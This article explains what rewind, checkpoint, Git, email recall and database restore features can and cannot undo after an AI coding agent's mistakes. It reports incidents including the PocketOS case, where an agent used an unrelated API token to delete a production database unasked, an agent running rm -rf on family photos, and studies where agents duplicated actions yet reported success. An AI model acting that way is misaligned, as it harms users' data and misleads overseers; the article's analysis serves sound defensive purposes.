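It is only partly right on Replit itself. By default, a rollback does not restore the database. The user has to tick "Database" under additional options, and that restores only the development database, which programmers use for testing. Restoring the production database, which holds real customers' records, takes a separate procedure. The developer in the example changed a table of real subscribers, so Replit's rollback would not have reversed that step either.

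Whether checkpoints are available also depends on where the agent runs. A user who could not find Cursor's restore button learned in the thread *Restore Checkpoint not an option* that Cursor omits it for cloud agents by design, because they make changes on a remote machine rather than in the local project. Copilot CLI offers no rewind for sessions that run remotely, and Kiro has no checkpoints in its web and mobile versions. Users who correctly understand how checkpoints work in one version of a product can therefore find them missing in another.

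### Restoring the code, the conversation or both

Claude Code's rewind menu can restore the code, the conversation or both. Cline offers the same three options and suggests restoring only the files when the discussion has been useful but the code broke, and only the conversation when the code is good but the discussion went off track. Copilot CLI can rewind the conversation alone or together with the files, but not the files alone. Restoring a checkpoint in Kiro's editor always rewinds both, so that the agent's context matches the files.

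The choice is easy to get wrong because the conversation window can look the same either way. If the developer restores only the conversation, the seven entries disappear just as they would after a full restore, but the source file keeps the agent's edit. Claude Code's menu gives one clue, since it includes the options to restore code only if there are tracked file changes to reverse. Those options are missing after a session in which the agent worked entirely through shell commands.

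A command's name is little guide to whether it restores files. In Copilot CLI, `/rewind` can restore files, but in Kiro's command-line version it only starts a new conversation from an earlier turn and leaves files unchanged. That version of Kiro has a separate, experimental checkpoint feature for files. Kiro's *Checkpointing* said in 2025 that the feature kept its shadow repository only until the session ended. In Hermes, `/undo` rewinds only the conversation, and `/rollback` restores files. If checkpoints are on and the undone turns changed any files, `/undo` adds a line that names those files and points to `/rollback`.

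Restoring only the files or only the conversation can also mislead the agent. For example, an agent might repair a faulty file, test it and note in the conversation that the tests passed. If the user then restores the files from before the repair but keeps the conversation, the fault returns while the note remains, so the agent may submit the faulty file without testing it again. Wu and colleagues found mismatches between saved parts in 249 of Cline's 347 executions and 240 of Hermes's, but none in the other three systems. Cline deliberately lets users restore files while keeping the conversation, which is often useful because it preserves what the agent has learned. In Hermes, the mismatch arose because a rollback could restore much older files while removing only the latest turn of the conversation.

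### The source file and the deleted templates

In all six products, a restore reverses step 1, the edit to the source file, if the developer picks an option that includes files and the main agent made the edit with its own editing tool. Copilot CLI has a narrow exception, which is that it skips a file if its contents no longer match what Copilot last wrote. If the developer had fixed even one typo in the source file before rewinding, both the fix and the agent's edit would have stayed. Kiro would have restored the file and lost the fix.

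Whether a restore reverses step 2, the deletion of the templates folder with a shell command, depends on the product. Cline can restore the folder from any checkpoint made before the deletion, and Replit returns all project files to their earlier state. In Claude Code and Kiro's editor, the folder stays deleted. The developer might not notice at first, because the same restore would correctly bring back the source file.

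Copilot CLI would have restored the folder in June 2026. Since August it has restored "the files Copilot changed", and GitHub's page does not make clear whether those include files that Copilot deleted through a shell command. Cursor's page is also unclear about this, and users have complained that deleted files stayed deleted, which is a reason not to count on Cursor to restore them. Hermes, with checkpoints on, would have a copy of the folder. But its ordinary rollback skips files that Hermes never wrote itself, so the developer might need the option that restores everything, which also overwrites manual edits.

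An agent can also delete files without running any command that looks like a deletion. In *Include `.gitignore`ed files in checkpoint* (2026), a Cursor user describes an agent that wrote a test and pointed it at the application's real data folder. The test began by wiping that folder, which destroyed chat logs, private keys and characters the user had created. The agent had run an ordinary test command, which is not on a list like the one Hermes watches for. The project's ignore rules covered the folder, so Git had no copy. The deletion bypassed the Recycle Bin, and the earliest surviving Windows snapshot dated from five hours after the deletion.

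The user asked Cursor for optional snapshots of ignored folders before an agent runs a command. Cline's shadow repository should already have held a copy of those folders, since Cline says it captures everything in the project. Docker's shadow repository would not, because it follows the ignore rules. The developer's templates were probably safer than this user's data, since programmers normally keep such files in Git, which can restore a folder from a saved version no matter which command deleted it.

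## What Git can and cannot recover after an agent's mistake

Git tutorials give programmers good reason to expect Git to recover what a checkpoint misses. Smashing Magazine's *A Guide To Undoing Mistakes With Git (Part 1)* (2021) says that "virtually nothing is beyond repair in Git". Atlassian, which sells tools for working with Git, tells programmers that "your code is always preserved", although getting it back may take some skill.

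Both tutorials are written for a person who makes one mistake and then stops to fix it. An agent can run dozens of commands before anyone looks, so although Git's rules are the same, the exceptions matter more. One exception, from the same Smashing Magazine guide, is that Git can't bring back edits that a programmer discards without ever saving them to Git. Whether Git can undo an agent's mistake therefore depends mostly on what Git had stored before the mistake.

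### What Git stores and when

A project under Git is a folder with a hidden subfolder, `.git`, that holds the project's history. People and agents edit the working files, which Git does not copy as they change. Saving a change takes two commands. First, `git add` copies a file's current contents into Git's database and adds that copy to the staging area, a list of what the next snapshot will contain. Then `git commit` records the snapshot with a message and a link to the previous one.

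Nobody can alter a commit once it is made. Even amending a commit writes a new one and leaves the old one intact, as the blog The Universe of Discourse (2022) explains. A branch is only a label on the newest commit in a line of work, and most commands that seem to delete history just move the label.

To recover a lost commit, the programmer has to find it again. Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery* gives an example in which a hard reset moves a branch with five commits back to the third, and the last two disappear from the displayed history. Git keeps a reflog, a record on the programmer's own machine of which commit the project was at after each move. The programmer looks up the earlier position and creates a new branch there, which restores both commits. The example then deletes that branch and the reflog, and finds the commits again with `git fsck`, which can list everything in the database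 that nothing else points to. A comic by Wizard Zines grades the reflog method "annoying" and the `git fsck` method "nightmare". Its last grade, "disaster", is for cases where recovery is impossible, which the comic's author had never seen.

Git's clean-up can delete a commit once no branch or reflog entry leads to it, so The Universe of Discourse overstates Git's protection when it describes old commits as staying in the repository forever. By default, a reflog entry expires after 90 days, or after 30 if its commit is no longer part of the branch, according to Git's manual. The clean-up also removes abandoned staged copies, by default once they are two weeks old, according to that command's manual page. It starts automatically only after several thousand loose items have built up, so a lost commit may last much longer than 30 days, but this isn't guaranteed.

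All of this happens on one machine until somebody pushes the commits to a server such as GitHub. Anyone who then clones the project (downloads a working copy with its Git data) normally gets the full pushed history. The reflog, the staging area and any uncommitted edits stay on the original machine.

### What an agent can destroy

*Undoing Things*, in Git's handbook, says that people can almost always recover committed work, but will probably never see uncommitted work again once they lose it. The following examples show what Git can and cannot recover after six mistakes an agent could make.

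| What the agent does | What survives | How to get it back |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrites a file that has uncommitted edits | The last staged or committed version | `git restore` |
| Deletes files that Git has never stored | Nothing in Git | A product checkpoint or a system backup, if there is one |
| Runs a hard reset | Commits, but not uncommitted edits | The reflog |
| Force-pushes over a colleague's commits | The commits, in any clone that has them | Push them again from that clone |
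| Deletes the whole project folder | Whatever someone had pushed | Clone the project again |
| Pushes a password | The password, in other people's copies | Nobody can withdraw it, so the owner has to change it |

An agent can overwrite a user's uncommitted edits while trying to undo its own mistake. If it makes a bad change to a file the user has been editing all morning and then runs `git restore` on it, the file returns to the last version in Git. This removes the user's edits from that morning as well as the agent's change.

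A hard reset discards uncommitted changes to every tracked file at once. If the user had staged an edit first, its contents are probably still in Git's database, and `git fsck` can list them, though without the file's name. A hard reset usually leaves untracked files alone, as programmers often assume, but it may overwrite them, according to Git's manual.

`git clean` deletes untracked files, and with the option `-x` it also deletes ignored ones. Git (2025) recommends `-x` for building a program from a pristine folder, so an agent may have a sensible reason to use it. By default, the command deletes nothing without the option `-f` ("force"), a requirement that makes a person pause but that an agent can meet by simply adding the option.

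Ignored files are often the ones people most need to keep. GitHub advises programmers to ignore files that are likely to contain passwords, so that nobody uploads them by accident, but then Git has no copy of those files. People often keep large data files out of Git too, because one huge file in the history makes every later clone of the project bigger.

Git cannot recover a deleted file that it never stored. *Undoing mistakes with Git*, a lab exercise from a programming course, suggests trying the editor's undo command and then the computer's trash folder. If neither works, the exercise says, "Sorry. It's gone." An agent that deletes files with the shell command `rm` usually bypasses both the editor and the trash, but some products keep a hidden shadow repository that may still have a copy.

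Deleting the project folder is worse than deleting only the files in it, because it also deletes `.git`, which contains the reflog. A fresh clone restores everything that had been pushed to the server, but unpushed commits are lost, as are unsaved edits.

### Fifty-four emptied files

In 2026, one user of Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in agent, recovered everything except uncommitted work after a bad script. *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files* describes how the user, _Z11, had asked the agent to reorganise firmware code. The agent wrote a short script to edit many files in one go, but the script opened each file for writing before reading it. Opening a file for writing empties it, so the script read nothing and wrote almost nothing back.

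A script affected about 54 source files and left many of them containing only a line break. Git's comparison with the last commit listed roughly 6,000 deleted lines. The agent had reported a successful build, but that build finished before the script ran, so it didn't test the emptied files. _Z11 clicked "Undo changes up to this point" and saw no effect and no error message. They then restored the project from Git, which brought back the committed versions but lost the uncommitted work.

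Git worked as its makers promise here. In such a case, the user loses whatever has changed since the last commit, and _Z11 did not say how much that was. Some of it may have been the agent's own work from earlier in the task. A commit just before the script ran would have saved all of it.

The account comes from one user, who withheld project details for privacy and posted no logs. Someone who replied on Google's forum could not reproduce the fault and asked for the prompt, the version and a recording. But the cause is easy to check, because a script written that way empties files on any computer.

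Cursor has recommended frequent commits because its own undo can delete files. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Bug*, someone answering for the company acknowledged that undo was deleting files instead of reverting changes for several users. They advised that, until a fix arrived, people should commit often before rolling back an agent's changes, so that Git could recover any files the rollback deleted.

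### Commits that have left the laptop

An ordinary push only adds commits to a branch on the server. A force-push replaces the server's version of the branch with the local one, which can remove colleagues' commits from that branch. People force-push to tidy up their own branches, and an agent might do it when the server rejects an ordinary push.

Commits dropped by a force-push are usually easy to recover. The colleague who made them still has them and can push them again, and GitHub's servers probably have them too. Neodyme, a security company, notes that a force-push only moves the remote branch back. GitHub's record of events still lists the earlier pushes, so a person can look up the identifier of a commit that no longer appears in the history. Brizinov concluded in *How I Scanned all of GitHub’s “Oops Commits” for Leaked Secrets* that, as far as anyone can tell, GitHub keeps such commits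 forever.

Commits can stay on GitHub after a force-push removes them from a branch. This helps a colleague whose work an agent has overwritten, but it also means that a password an agent has pushed can stay exposed. Brizinov searched public commits that developers had force-pushed away since 2020 and found working secrets that earned $25,000 in bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report security holes. Truffle Security, which collaborated on the search, counts tens of millions of these commits in public view. Even deleting the whole project may not remove the password. Truffle Security showed that if someone has forked a public project, which means making their own copy of it on GitHub, the original's commits remain accessible through the fork.

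GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* recommends first revoking or replacing a committed secret, which may be all that is needed. Removing it from the history is slow and can be undone. The owner has to rewrite the commit that introduced the secret and every commit after it, then force-push the result. The old commits remain in other people's clones and forks, which GitHub cannot clean up for the owner. If one colleague with an old clone runs an ordinary pull and push, the secret returns to the repository. GitHub's support staff can delete the copies in its cached pages and pull requests (proposals to merge a branch), but only where replacing the secret would not remove the risk.

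Agents may make it more common for developers to commit secrets by mistake. GitGuardian, a company that scans code for leaked secrets, found them in 3.2% of public commits made with Claude Code's help in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all public commits on GitHub. GitGuardian cautions against blaming the gap simply on the tool, since developers remain in control. The projects may also differ, because people who build with an AI agent may be more likely to need keys for AI services.

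### Undo commands under test

Even when all the changes are local, the usual command for undoing a Git operation may not restore everything. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested this in *Can You Undo It?* while building a catalogue of agents' tools rated by how reversible their effects are. They took unmodified Git tools that agents can call, ran them on small test repositories, and then applied an undo command. They compared the repositories before and after, checking the branch position, the staging area, the working files and the markers that Git keeps while a merge is pending.

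After an ordinary commit, a soft reset restored all four. A soft reset moves the branch label back without changing the files or the staging area, so it is the natural way to undo a commit. It failed on a merge, which combines two branches. Until someone commits the merge, Git keeps small marker files that record which branch is joining. Git removed these files when the agent's tool committed the merge, and the soft reset did not restore them.

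The failure is easy to miss because the files look right. If the user commits again, Git creates an ordinary commit that contains the merged text but doesn't record that the two branches were joined. A later merge may bring up the same changes and conflicts again. The original merge commit still exists, and someone who notices the problem could find it through the reflog. Waghmare and Sufi therefore claim only that the documented undo fails in this situation, not that recovery is impossible. But their draft catalogue had rated the commit tool as fully restorable, and their suggested policy lets an agent use tools with that rating first and notify the user afterwards.

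Two other tests went wrong in more ordinary ways:

- A colleague added a commit after the agent's. The undo command steps back by one commit, so it removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on disk. When Waghmare and Sufi added a check that the agent's commit was still the newest, the undo stopped without changing anything.
- A user had staged an older version of a file and then kept editing it. The agent's tool cleared the staging area. Staging the file again picked up the newer version, and the user's selection was gone.

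Each test used two sample texts, and a complete repeat gave identical results. Git does the same thing every time in the same situation, so this is enough to establish that the failures happen, but not how often users encounter them. Waghmare and Sufi chose situations that seemed likely to expose a weakness, and most people who undo a commit are not in the middle of a merge.

Waghmare and Sufi conclude that having an undo command is not enough reason to let an agent act alone. The second test is the strongest practical support for this, because agents often work on projects that other people are changing too. Git has a safer command for that case, `git revert`, which Waghmare and Sufi did not test. It adds a new commit that reverses a particular earlier one.

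### When Git is enough

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent undoing the change must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it. Git meets the first requirement for committed files. It usually meets the second on a programmer's own branch, but a shared branch may have protections that only an administrator can lift. Git does not meet the third because it does not stop outsiders from seeing the changed state or acting on it.

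Programmers are largely right to believe that they can recover committed text files after an agent's mistake if a server holds an intact copy. Wizard Zines' rule is that if you have ever committed your code, you can get it back. However, someone has to notice the loss before Git's clean-up removes an abandoned commit, and has to know which command to use. An agent that can force-push or delete branches with the user's credentials can also damage the copy on the server. Protection rules on the server are a better safeguard against this than an instruction in the prompt.

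Git cannot recover work done since the last commit or files that it ignores, and it cannot undo the harm once somebody else has read something damaging. Committing before each task and pushing the result prevents most losses of uncommitted work, but does not help with ignored files or with what others have already read.

In the example, the branch the agent pushed in step 3 stays on the server after the rewind. The developer can delete it there with one command, and should ask the colleague who may have fetched it to discard their copy. Cleanup has no fixed deadline but gets harder once somebody merges the branch into the main program. The developer would then use `git revert`, a form of compensation that returns the plan to the code and leaves both its removal and its return in the history.

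The push also partly helps the developer with step 2. An agent can push only what it has committed, so the project has a commit from before the agent's changes. If Git was tracking the templates folder, the developer can restore it from that commit.

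## Sent messages, API calls and database writes

Steps 4 and 5 of the developer's run changed things that neither a checkpoint nor Git stores. Even if the harness had a copy of the subscriber table, restoring it would mean sending a new command to the company's database server, and that command could fail or overwrite what colleagues had entered in the meantime. A copy wouldn't help with the email, because undoing it would mean removing the message from the customer's inbox, which the harness doesn't control.

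### Unsending an email

Even deleting the message from the inbox would not fully reverse step 5, because the customer may have already read it. Waghmare and Sufi treat intended delivery to outsiders as disclosure, which they class as irreversible even if the sender can later delete the stored message.

Mail programs offer commands called "undo send" and "recall". After the user clicks "Send", Gmail holds the message for a few seconds before sending it, and clicking "Undo" in that time turns it back into a draft. The delay is five seconds by default, according to Levine's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* (2023), and the longest setting is 30 seconds, according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*. The University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* warns its Gmail users that they cannot recall a message after the delay ends.

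Thirty seconds is enough for a person who notices a wrong address just after clicking Send. It is little use to the developer, whose agent took two more steps after sending the email and finished before anyone looked. The undo button also appears in Gmail's own window, which nobody is watching when an agent sends the mail. A harness could use a longer delay, holding outgoing messages until the user has reviewed the run, much as Brown and Patterson's mail server held its final failure notices for four hours. This would delay urgent messages too.

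Message recall deletes an email from the recipient's mailbox after delivery. Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) reports a success rate of more than 90%, compared with 40% for the older version in Outlook. The new version can delete messages the recipient has already read, so a successful recall doesn't mean nobody saw the message. It doesn't delete copies that a recipient forwarded by hand, and if the mailbox is under a legal hold, the recalled message still appears in legal searches.

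At first, recall worked only inside the sender's own organisation. In July 2026 Microsoft announced that it would extend recall to other organisations that use Microsoft 365, with the rollout due to finish by early September. The feature is off by default, according to Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online*, so the receiving organisation has to switch it on and list the senders it will accept recalls from. For a message to a Gmail or Proton address, the sender "can do nothing about it", according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026).

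### What it takes to reverse an API call

Email is one of many services that agents reach through an API. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a true rollback of actions in these services would require the system to be able to run an inverse operation for every operation since the checkpoint, restoring the outside state.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) points out that even where an inverse or compensating operation exists, the agent still has to find it and give it the right inputs. Those inputs are easy to lose. Cancelling a booking, for example, usually requires the booking number from the reply to the original request, and rewinding the conversation removes that reply. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that requests a new access key for a cloud service and crashes before recording the key's identifier. After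 the rollback, it requests and manages a second key, while the first stays active and untracked. A user who plans to clean up after an agent should therefore copy any booking numbers and identifiers before rewinding.

Permissions can also prevent a reversal. An account that can create records might not be allowed to delete them, and some reversals depend on another company's staff. Even a successful reversal leaves traces, such as audit log entries and whatever other people saw in the meantime.

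Waghmare and Sufi combine these considerations in five classes, which they propose as a guide to how freely an agent may act:

| Class | What belongs in it | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the agent can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify the user |
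| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, destruction beyond recovery, or another effect that nobody can recall or make up for | Never act alone |

Waghmare and Sufi's classes resemble those of Zhai and colleagues, but the two schemes classify sent email differently. Zhai and colleagues count it as compensable because a correction can follow it. For Waghmare and Sufi, a correction doesn't take back what the reader has learned. A correction is enough when the email gave the wrong meeting time, but not when it leaked a salary list.

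Waghmare and Sufi catalogued 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They judged that 333 of the tools change nothing. Of the other 203, they classed 115 (57%) as irreversible and only 31 as restorable. These counts don't measure how often agents use each tool, and an agent that mostly edits files may rarely call an irreversible one.

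The labels are also drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed in batches. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft. Another 67 put the tool in a class that is harder to reverse, and six put it in an easier one. Matches were most common for tools labeled "irreversible" (30 of 34), while only one of the 31 "restorable" labels matched. The review was not independent, since Sufi is a coauthor and worked from AI suggestions, but it gives no reason to think that the drafts exaggerate how much is irreversible.

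MCP lets the maker of a tool mark it as read-only or destructive, but has no mark for actions that are compensable, meaning that a later action can offset their effects. A harness that relies on these marks therefore cannot distinguish a booking that can be cancelled for a fee from a permanent deletion.

### Databases before and after a commit

Databases have had an undo command, `ROLLBACK`, for decades, so programmers may expect database writes to be easier to reverse than sent emails. A transaction is a group of changes that the database treats as one, and `ROLLBACK` discards all of them, but only before the program commits the transaction. After the commit, reversing the changes takes another write.

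An agent's tools may commit database changes before anyone can cancel them. Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool that writes to a SQLite database. The tool committed each update before it reported back to the agent, so when they ran `ROLLBACK` afterwards, there was no open transaction to cancel.

Saving the old value before the update worked better. The reverse update then wrote that value back only if the row still held what the agent had written. This restored the row and kept a later change somebody had made to a different row. If somebody had since changed the same row, the reverse update left the newer value alone. That is probably the right outcome, but a person then has to decide which value is correct.

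Reversing the creation of a table was riskier. Deleting the new table returned the database to its original state, but it also deleted any rows somebody had added in the meantime. A test that only compared the database before and after would have counted this as a perfect undo. If the table numbered its rows automatically, deleting it also left behind an empty internal table that SQLite uses for counting. The leftover table does little harm, but it shows why Waghmare and Sufi rated the tool as compensable instead of restorable.

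The tests used a small local database, and two people never wrote to it at the same time. In a busy company database, a reverse update would be more likely to conflict with other people's changes.

Often nobody has saved the old value, but a point-in-time restore can still return the whole database to a chosen moment if the feature was already switched on. Replit turns it on for every new production database and lets people restore to any second in the past seven days. Users on some paid plans can extend this period to 28 days, and anyone can shorten it to six hours or switch the feature off. Only people who can edit the database can restore it.

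A point-in-time restore discards everything written since the chosen moment. If an agent damages a table at 2 p.m. and somebody restores the database at 5 p.m. to its state just before the damage, three hours of customers' orders disappear too. After a restore on Replit, the user can go back to an earlier moment but not forward to a later one, so choosing too early a moment is hard to undo.

Replit also offers a safer way to use the same history. The user can open a read-only view of the database as it was at a past time and look up the old values without changing the live data. Somebody still has to write those values back, but this approach keeps later orders. The view may not be available if the database's credentials have changed since that past time.

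Replit's checkpoint rollback doesn't change the production database, which has a separate restore that doesn't change the app's code. To return both to the same moment, the user restores the database, rolls the code back to the matching checkpoint and publishes the app again.

### Planning the compensation in advance

The saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced for long database jobs, is now a standard way to organise compensation across several services. Programmers write a compensating action for each step that can have one before the job runs. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* uses the example of a travel website, which might go like this:

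1. The site books three flights. After each booking it records the booking number and how to cancel.
2. It tries to reserve a hotel room, and the hotel is full.
3. It offers a different hotel, because that is better for most customers than losing the flights.
4. The customer gives up on the trip, so the site cancels the flights, using the recorded numbers.
5. One cancellation fails partway. The site repeats it, which is safe because the programmers made sure that cancelling twice has the same effect as cancelling once.
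6. An airline keeps part of the fare, so the customer ends up with no trip and slightly less money.

The site does not restore an old copy of its data, because that could overwrite bookings other customers had made in the meantime. It lets the customer choose between another hotel and no trip. If a cancellation keeps failing, a staff member has to step in.

According to arc42's *saga pattern*, a saga ends either completed or compensated, and the audit records remain after compensation. Some sagas have a pivot, a step after which the system can only go forward. Microsoft advises programmers to identify irreversible steps and put them after all the critical checks. The developer's agent instead emailed the customer before anyone had confirmed that it was retiring the right plan. If it had asked for approval first and sent the email last, the developer would not have had to write a correction.

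Sagas suit jobs whose steps are known in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. Agent harnesses don't offer built-in compensation. A user can ask the agent to undo its actions, but the model then has to work out what to reverse, and with which inputs, from the conversation and the tool descriptions.

### Acting twice after a restore

Restoring a checkpoint can also cause new external effects, because it removes the agent's record of what it has already done. Suppose an agent pays an approved invoice and then requests a receipt, but the receipt service doesn't respond. Because the step is unfinished, the harness has not saved a new checkpoint. When the agent resumes from the previous one, its records list the invoice as approved but unpaid, so it pays again. Wu and colleagues produced such a double payment in LangGraph by making the receipt check fail.

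A deliberate rewind creates the same risk. If the developer rewinds, corrects the name of the plan and sends the request again, the agent starts from a conversation with no record of having paid the designer. Unless the developer mentions the payment, the agent may well pay again.

Recording the payment before making it doesn't solve the problem. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 interrupted workflows, and recovery failed in 90 when the agent acted first and in 93 when it recorded first. An agent that pays first may pay again after the restore, while one that records first may skip a payment it recorded but never made. For an invoice, skipping may be the less harmful mistake, since the designer will probably ask for the money.

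A better remedy is for the program to attach an idempotency key, a unique label, to its request so that the payment service can recognise a repeat. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the payment company saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns it for any later request with the same key. If the payment succeeded but the reply was lost, the program can resend the request without charging the customer twice. Stripe rejects a repeated key if the details of the request have changed. Keys can expire once they are at least 24 hours old, after which Stripe treats a reused key as a new request, so they offer less protection to someone who rewinds a week later.

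The key also has to survive the rollback. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that retries a transfer after a restore but generates a new key for it, so the service cannot recognise the repeat. None of the 12 agent frameworks surveyed in the paper guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. One solution is for the harness to store keys where a rollback doesn't affect them. Another is to compute the key from the action itself. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a tool wrapper that derives the key from the agent, the type of action, its contents and a time window. An agent that repeats an identical payment soon after a restore should then produce the same key, even if it doesn't remember the first attempt.

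In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how much keys help when a request times out or the network delivers it twice. Li ran 25,930 trials in which agents built on nine recent models used simulated services such as billing, email and databases. When an action had succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of trials, because they checked whether the action had gone through before retrying. When the original request was still in transit, the same models created duplicates in 56% of trials, because the check found nothing and they sent the request again.

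Offering a key on every write reduced duplicates from 28% to 4% across the faults in Li's main comparison. The agents attached keys in 98% of trials without extra prompting. Nearly all the remaining duplicates came from agents that sent their first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry.

Agents can duplicate actions more often when they have an unreliable way to check past actions than when they have none. When a service offered no way to look up past actions, the agents usually asked a simulated human operator, and they duplicated the action in 13% of trials. When lookup was available, they duplicated it in around 30% of trials because they relied on search results that did not yet show the original request.

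The agent may not tell users about the mistake. In 90% of the trials with a duplicate, it reported that it had completed the task. Li counts a duplicate even if the agent later reversed it, reasoning that "a refunded double charge was still charged".

Li's agents still remembered that their first attempt had timed out, so they had a reason to check. After a rollback, an agent may not remember its earlier attempt, so the 0.5% is probably too optimistic for that case. After a rewind, it is safest for the user to tell the agent what it has already sent, paid and changed.

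### The subscribers and the email

Rewind does not undo the agent's changes to the subscriber table in step 4. Someone with write access to the production database has to repair it, which is easy if the agent or a colleague saved a list of who was on which plan. Otherwise the developer needs the database's history from just before the run. If the company hosted its database on Replit with the default settings, the developer would have seven days to look up the old rows. They could then move subscribers back to their old plans, except anyone who had changed plan since. Restoring the whole database might be quicker, but it would discard every later sign-up and order, so it makes sense only if the agent damaged far more than this table.

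The email from step 5 stays in the customer's inbox, unless the customer's organisation uses Microsoft 365 and has agreed to accept recalls from the developer's company. The realistic remedy is to compensate by sending a second email that corrects the first. The correction has no fixed deadline, but it helps less once the customer has cancelled or switched plans because of the announcement. The developer should repair the table quickly and then send the correction, so that a customer who checks their account finds the old plan restored.

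## Trash folders, retention periods and backups when an agent deletes through an API

Step 6, the deleted price list, may be easier to reverse than the email. Online services often use soft delete, which hides an item but keeps it recoverable for a set time, as in a trash folder. But many services also have a command that skips the trash, and an agent working through an API can use it without the user noticing.

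### Why people expect deleted files to come back

People are used to being able to recover what they delete in ordinary software. Deleted files in Google Drive and deleted messages in Gmail normally stay in the trash for 30 days. iCloud Drive also keeps deleted files for 30 days, whichever device the person used to delete them, according to Apple's *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com*. Google tells Drive users that files are "deleted forever" after the trash, but adds that users may still be able to recover them.

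Employees often don't know that their company's administrator can still restore data after it leaves the trash. For Gmail messages, administrators have 25 days from that point, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. They have the same 25 days for Drive files, according to Google's *Recover deleted files and folders for Drive users*. However, they can't restore a single Drive file, only everything the user deleted within a range of dates.

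Researchers have mostly studied how people delete their own data. In *If I press delete, it’s gone*, Murillo, Kramm and colleagues (2018) interviewed 22 people and found two main views of online deletion, one limited to the interface and one that goes beyond it. *I feel stupid I can’t delete*, a study of 26 cloud users, found that deletions failed partly because users didn't fully understand how the cloud works. Cheng and Ramokapane (2025) found that 20 users of Amazon Alexa and Google Home had very different ideas about deletion and recovery. These studies are only indirect evidence about agents, but someone who doesn't think beyond the interface will probably check the trash after an agent's mistake and, if the file isn't there, conclude that it no longer exists.

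### Two commands for one deletion

Each of these places has one way of deleting that is easy to reverse and another that isn't:

| Place | Recoverable | Permanent, or skips the trash |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | `messages.trash` | `messages.delete` |
| Google Drive | Setting a file's `trashed` field to true | `files.delete` |
| Amazon S3, with versioning on | A delete request that names only the file | A delete request that also names a version |
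| Desktop computer | Moving a file to the trash | The shell command `rm` |

Gmail's permanent delete command takes effect immediately and nobody can undo it, according to *Method*, Google's reference page for the command. Google advises programmers to prefer `messages.trash`. Drive has no "trash" command for a single file, so a program has to update the file's record to trash it, according to Google's developer guide. An agent told to "delete" something might reasonably pick the command with that name. Google warns that using `files.delete` on a folder also removes everything inside that the user owns.

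Amazon's file storage, S3, keeps earlier copies of each file if someone has turned on versioning. According to AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket*, a delete request that doesn't name a version then leaves the stored copies in place. S3 puts a marker on top of them and responds to later requests as though the file were gone, and removing the marker brings the file back. A request that names a version erases that version permanently. On the AWS website, a person has to type "permanently delete" first, but from the command line it takes a single command. AWS also publishes sample code that erases every version of a file. The code selects files by the start of their names, so an agent that copied it to remove `prices` would also erase `prices-2026`.

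Gmail users can stop an agent from bypassing the trash by granting it only the `gmail.modify` permission, which still lets it read and send mail. Bypassing the trash requires the full-access permission. But in Drive, the general permission is enough to delete files permanently with `files.delete`.

Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, to organise his wife's desktop. As Landymore recounts in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, the agent ran `rm -rf` on a folder it took to be empty and deleted 15 years of family photos. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* puts the number of photos at more than 15,000. Davidov found nothing in the computer's trash, which `rm` bypasses, or in iCloud. He then called Apple support, who told him about an iCloud recovery feature he hadn't known about, and he got the photos back.

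### How PocketOS lost its database

The fullest public account of an agent deleting data through an unprotected API path concerns PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental businesses. PocketOS kept its database at Railway, a cloud hosting company. The deletion happened on Friday, 24 April 2026. The founder described it the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and Railway gave its own account the following week (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

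The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate set-up for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created that token to manage web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single `volumeDelete` request for a volume that turned out to hold the production database. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds and Railway required no confirmation.

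Abdelwahab writes that Railway's API carried out the agent's deletion request just as it would have for a script. When customers deleted a volume through the dashboard, the website where they manage their services, Railway waited 48 hours in case they changed their minds, but it deleted volumes immediately when the request came through the API.

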